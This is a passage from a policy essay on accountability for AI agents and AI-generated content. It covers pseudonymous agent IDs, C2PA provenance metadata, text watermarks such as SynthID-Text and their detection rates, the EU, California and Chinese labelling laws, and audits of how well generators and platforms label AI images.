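Without such a reason, issuers may check very little. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which often certified websites' privacy policies without any checks. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified. Agent IDs could have the same problem if issuers compete for customers and lose nothing when an operator they approved causes harm.

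### Privacy, and identities that only a court can open

Flanagan objects that an agent's dealings can reveal much more about its user than ordinary browsing does. An airline that might otherwise learn only that someone looked at flights might learn from an agent's instructions that the person has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If the same ID appeared at every site, companies could combine these details. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that services might rank users by such records and unfairly refuse some of them.

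Another risk is that an OpenID provider involved in every login can track a person's agents from site to site, as South and colleagues acknowledge.

One reply is that a customer can be held accountable without every site learning their name. The provider can give each site a different pseudonym for the same customer, so that the shop and the airline can't match their records by ID. The agent can also carry a credential that reveals only what a site needs, for example that a real person has authorised it to spend $120. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a trusted intermediary keep the legal identity and release it only for purposes such as legal action. They compare this to internet providers, which can identify a subscriber for a criminal investigation. A shop that the customer cheated could then get their name, while other shops would still have only a pseudonym.

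The anonymous credentials that Rescorla and Barnes proposed for bots offer stronger privacy, but nobody can investigate what a particular bot did. A pseudonym that a court can unmask helps victims more but requires more trust in the intermediary, because thieves could steal its records and a government could force it to identify a whistleblower. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and on what grounds, and without strict rules on both, a promise of confidentiality offers little protection.

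Pseudonyms also protect privacy least in ordinary shopping, because the customer usually has to give the shop a delivery address. They would hide more from sites where the agent only reads pages, but those sites seldom need to know who is responsible. Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that any requirement start with large payments and with agents that contact people, and that agents without IDs keep some access to services. This approach would leave most browsing anonymous and require IDs where victims are most likely to need to know who is responsible.

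## Labels and provenance marks required on AI output

Signatures and IDs reach only the site or company an agent deals with. People who later read the agent's review or see its pictures usually have only the content to go by. The EU, California and China now require many AI companies to mark such content as AI-made. The two main kinds of mark are signed metadata and watermarks.

### Signed metadata

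The leading standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When someone asks an AI tool for a picture of a hotel's pool, the process is roughly this:

1. The tool generates the picture and computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the picture.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, its own name and a statement that AI generated the picture.
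3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches it to the file as metadata, information stored alongside the picture.
4. A platform that receives the file recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks that the signer is on a list of trusted ones. It can then show viewers a label.

The signature exposes any change to the record or the picture, but anyone can delete the record without changing how the picture looks, and a screenshot doesn't include it. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). A service can sometimes recover a lost record by matching the picture against a database of fingerprints computed from earlier pictures.

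### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it survives the loss of metadata. In a picture, it consists of small changes to the pixels that a detector can find but people don't notice.

Text watermarks work through the choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini assistant since 2024. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of one) from a list of possibilities with different probabilities. SynthID-Text draws several candidates from this list, uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each a random-looking score, and picks one through a tournament that favours high scores. A detector with the same key recomputes the scores and averages them over the passage.

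A simplified version shows why length and freedom of choice matter. Let each candidate score 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model draw two candidates and keep the higher. Ordinary text then averages 0.5. If the two draws give the same token with probability *h*, watermarked text averages

0.5 + 0.25(1 − *h*)

Over *n* tokens, chance typically moves the average by about 0.5/√*n*, or 0.035 for 200 tokens. With *h* at 0.6, the watermark adds 0.10, which stands out. In computer code, the next token is often nearly certain, and with *h* at 0.95 the watermark adds only 0.0125, too little to distinguish from chance over 200 tokens.

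Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly released models, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. The detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56–59% of those of 400. It did barely better than chance on code. Their detector used a simple average, and Google also publishes a trained one that may do better.

Light editing leaves most of a text watermark in place, but rewording the text with another AI model greatly weakens it, and translation removes it. Text that a person wrote and a model only edited also carries the watermark, which can make it look AI-written. Masnick (2026) objects that a label meaning only "some AI was used" lumps deception together with legitimate help for disabled people and those writing in a second language.

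### The laws and their dates

| Rule | Applies from | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2, 2026 | Providers of chatbots and agents must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Article 50(2) | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | Providers of generators must put machine-readable marks on their output |
| Article 50(4) | August 2, 2026 | Businesses that use generators must visibly label deepfakes and some published text |
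| California's bot law | July 1, 2019 | Nobody may use a bot that conceals what it is to deceive people into a purchase or a vote |
| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | Large providers must put hidden marks in pictures, video and audio, and offer a free detector |
| China's labelling measures | September 1, 2025 | Providers must add visible labels and metadata, and platforms must check for them |

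The later date for Article 50(2) comes from the European Union's 2026 amendment to the Act, which gave existing systems four more months to comply. That extension ended three days ago. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

A voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, fills in the technical detail. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, it calls for at least two kinds of machine-readable mark, such as signed metadata plus a watermark. Free-form text needs only one, since it can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no watermark. Providers that sign must offer a detector and, by February 2, 2027, make it possible to check content for watermarks without trying each company's detector in turn. According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking by November 18, including OpenAI,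 Google, Meta and Anthropic, but not Midjourney or Stability AI, two well-known makers of image generators. Those two must still obey the Act, but have to show in their own way that they do.

California's Transparency Act covers providers with more than a million monthly users. A later amendment extends it to large platforms, which from January 1, 2027 must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it. China's rules have put duties on platforms from the start. A platform there must label a post if its metadata identifies it as AI-generated, or label it as suspected AI content if the metadata is missing but the platform detects other signs. The EU puts few duties on platforms. The law firm Covington reads the draft guidelines as placing no labelling duty on a platform that only spreads other people's AI content, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks.

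### What EU law asks of an agent

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 20, 2026, as Paul Weiss summarises them, an agent dealing with a person must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. That goes further than Web Bot Auth, which deliberately does not identify the user. But the guidelines aren't binding, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

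The table applies the rules to a hotel booking agent that also writes and makes pictures.

| What the agent produces | What the rules seem to require |
|---|---|
| A request to the hotel's web server | Nothing |
| A message to the hotel's receptionist | Disclosure that it is AI and for whom it acts |
| An 80-word review of the hotel | No watermark, and normally no visible label |
| A realistic picture of a pool the hotel doesn't have | Two hidden marks, plus a visible label if a business publishes it |
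| A 600-word article on a local election | A watermark, plus a visible label unless a competent editor takes responsibility for it |

The first row follows from the scope of Article 50(1), which covers systems that interact directly with people, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains. So the Act doesn't require agents to identify themselves to websites. A signed request also wouldn't satisfy the duty towards the receptionist, because under the guidelines, a disclosure that only a machine can read isn't enough.

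Reviews are the largest gap. Most are far shorter than 150 words, and the labelling duty for text covers only matters of public interest. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the Act puts no obligations on end users, so a guest who posts the fake pool picture does not have to label it, though the picture should still carry the generator's hidden marks. Californian law might apply to a seller whose undisclosed bot posts praise to win customers, but someone would first have to recognise that the reviewer is a bot.

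### How many generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators in a study published in 2025, before the European duties applied. They asked each tool for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the files, documentation and any public code for marks.

Nineteen tools (38%) used some machine-readable mark, but five of them marked only some pictures, so only 28% marked their pictures consistently. Twelve used metadata, the kind of mark that is easiest to remove, and only five of those followed C2PA. Nine tools put a visible label on the picture, and five of those let users avoid it.

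Eight of the ten companies running their own models marked their output, compared with 11 of the other 40 tools. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supply a watermarking program with some of their open models, but the researchers couldn't find the watermark in the output of many tools built on those models. Networks can lose their filters in a similar way when operators replace routers. The 38% is a share of tools, and the big companies' tools probably make far more pictures than the small apps, so the share of pictures with marks may have been higher.

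### How many platforms show the marks

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn. But these were easy cases, because the items were made openly with tools from three companies that had promised to help, and nobody had tried to remove the marks.

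Some failures came from incompatibility. Meta's AI tool marked its pictures with an IPTC label that Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to the IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the press. Other failures came from platforms' choices. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

Instagram has since put more of the responsibility for labelling AI pictures and videos on creators, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). This helps with honest creators, but a dishonest one can still post AI content without declaring it.

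In the first test after the August deadline, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 large providers. Seven appeared to have no public detector, although Californian law already required one. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test picture from its own tool.

### How the incentives compare with SAV

A company bears the cost of marking its output, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise be deceived. Its customers may also dislike the marks. Three of the tools in the 2025 study put a visible label only on pictures from the free version, so avoiding the label was part of what customers paid for. After Anthropic announced in August 2026 that all new Claude models would watermark their text, with no way to opt out, the business press reported that users were cancelling subscriptions. A program that its makers said would remove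 the watermark got more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, without any published evidence that it worked. Network operators who filter also risk losing customers.

A fraudster also needs only one good generator that leaves no mark, and anyone who runs an open model at home can switch off the watermarking.

Outsiders can check marks on AI-generated pictures more easily than they can check SAV. Anyone can generate a picture and look for the mark, whereas testing a network requires a machine inside it. This makes a legal duty to mark pictures easier to enforce, and some companies committed to watermarking only once the new laws applied. Marks on text are harder to check. The law firm PLMJ reports that the European code lets only specialists use less reliable detectors, including those for text watermarks, so a hotel owner may not be able to check a suspicious review. Nemecek and colleagues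 also argue that outsiders can't verify what Anthropic and Google say about their watermarks.

AI companies also have private reasons to mark their output. Models get worse when they train on AI output, so it helps a developer to recognise its own. Publishers of genuine material have the strongest private incentive. A news agency that signs its photographs with C2PA makes forgeries in its name easier to expose, much as an address holder protects itself by signing its routes. LinkedIn already shows a "CR" badge on pictures with verified records, and a viewer who selects it can see the camera or software used and who issued the record, according to CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*. We might therefore expect proof of origin to spread faster among publishers than marks spread among makers of deceptive pictures.

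Proof of origin can also expose people. Masnick relays a scenario from WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to leak footage anonymously, but her distributors require C2PA software. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the footage might identify her even though she never used AI.

### Does a label make everything else look real?

Critics of labelling argue that once people get used to labels on AI pictures, they will assume unlabelled ones are genuine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a comparable effect in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. When only some false headlines carried a warning, people rated the other false ones as more accurate, which the researchers called the implied truth effect. Labelling a picture as AI-made doesn't mark it as misleading, so the effect may not be the same size.

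How much trust an unlabelled picture deserves depends on how many AI pictures get labels. If a share *x* of pictures comes from AI, and the platform labels a share *y* of those and never labels a real one by mistake, the chance that an unlabelled picture comes from AI is

*x*(1 − *y*)/(1 − *xy*)

If *x*, the share of pictures that are AI-made, is 30% and platforms label 14% of those, as Instagram does, an unlabelled picture still has a 27% chance of being AI-made. A viewer can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing label. The chance falls to 12% at LinkedIn's labelling rate of 67%, and would fall to 2% at a rate of 95%. Viewers would then be right to trust most unlabelled pictures, but fraudsters could exploit that trust by using tools that don't add marks. The objection therefore becomes more serious as honest companies comply.

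Supporters can reply that genuine pictures should be signed too. Viewers could then learn to look for proof of origin and treat a picture with neither kind of mark as unknown. This is the right approach for news photographs, where the publisher wants to be recognised. For pictures from ordinary people, it can work only once most cameras and phones sign what they take, because until then nearly all of them would count as unknown. California will require makers to offer this option on new devices from 2028, but photographers will be free to leave it off, and some, like the filmmaker, will have good reason to.
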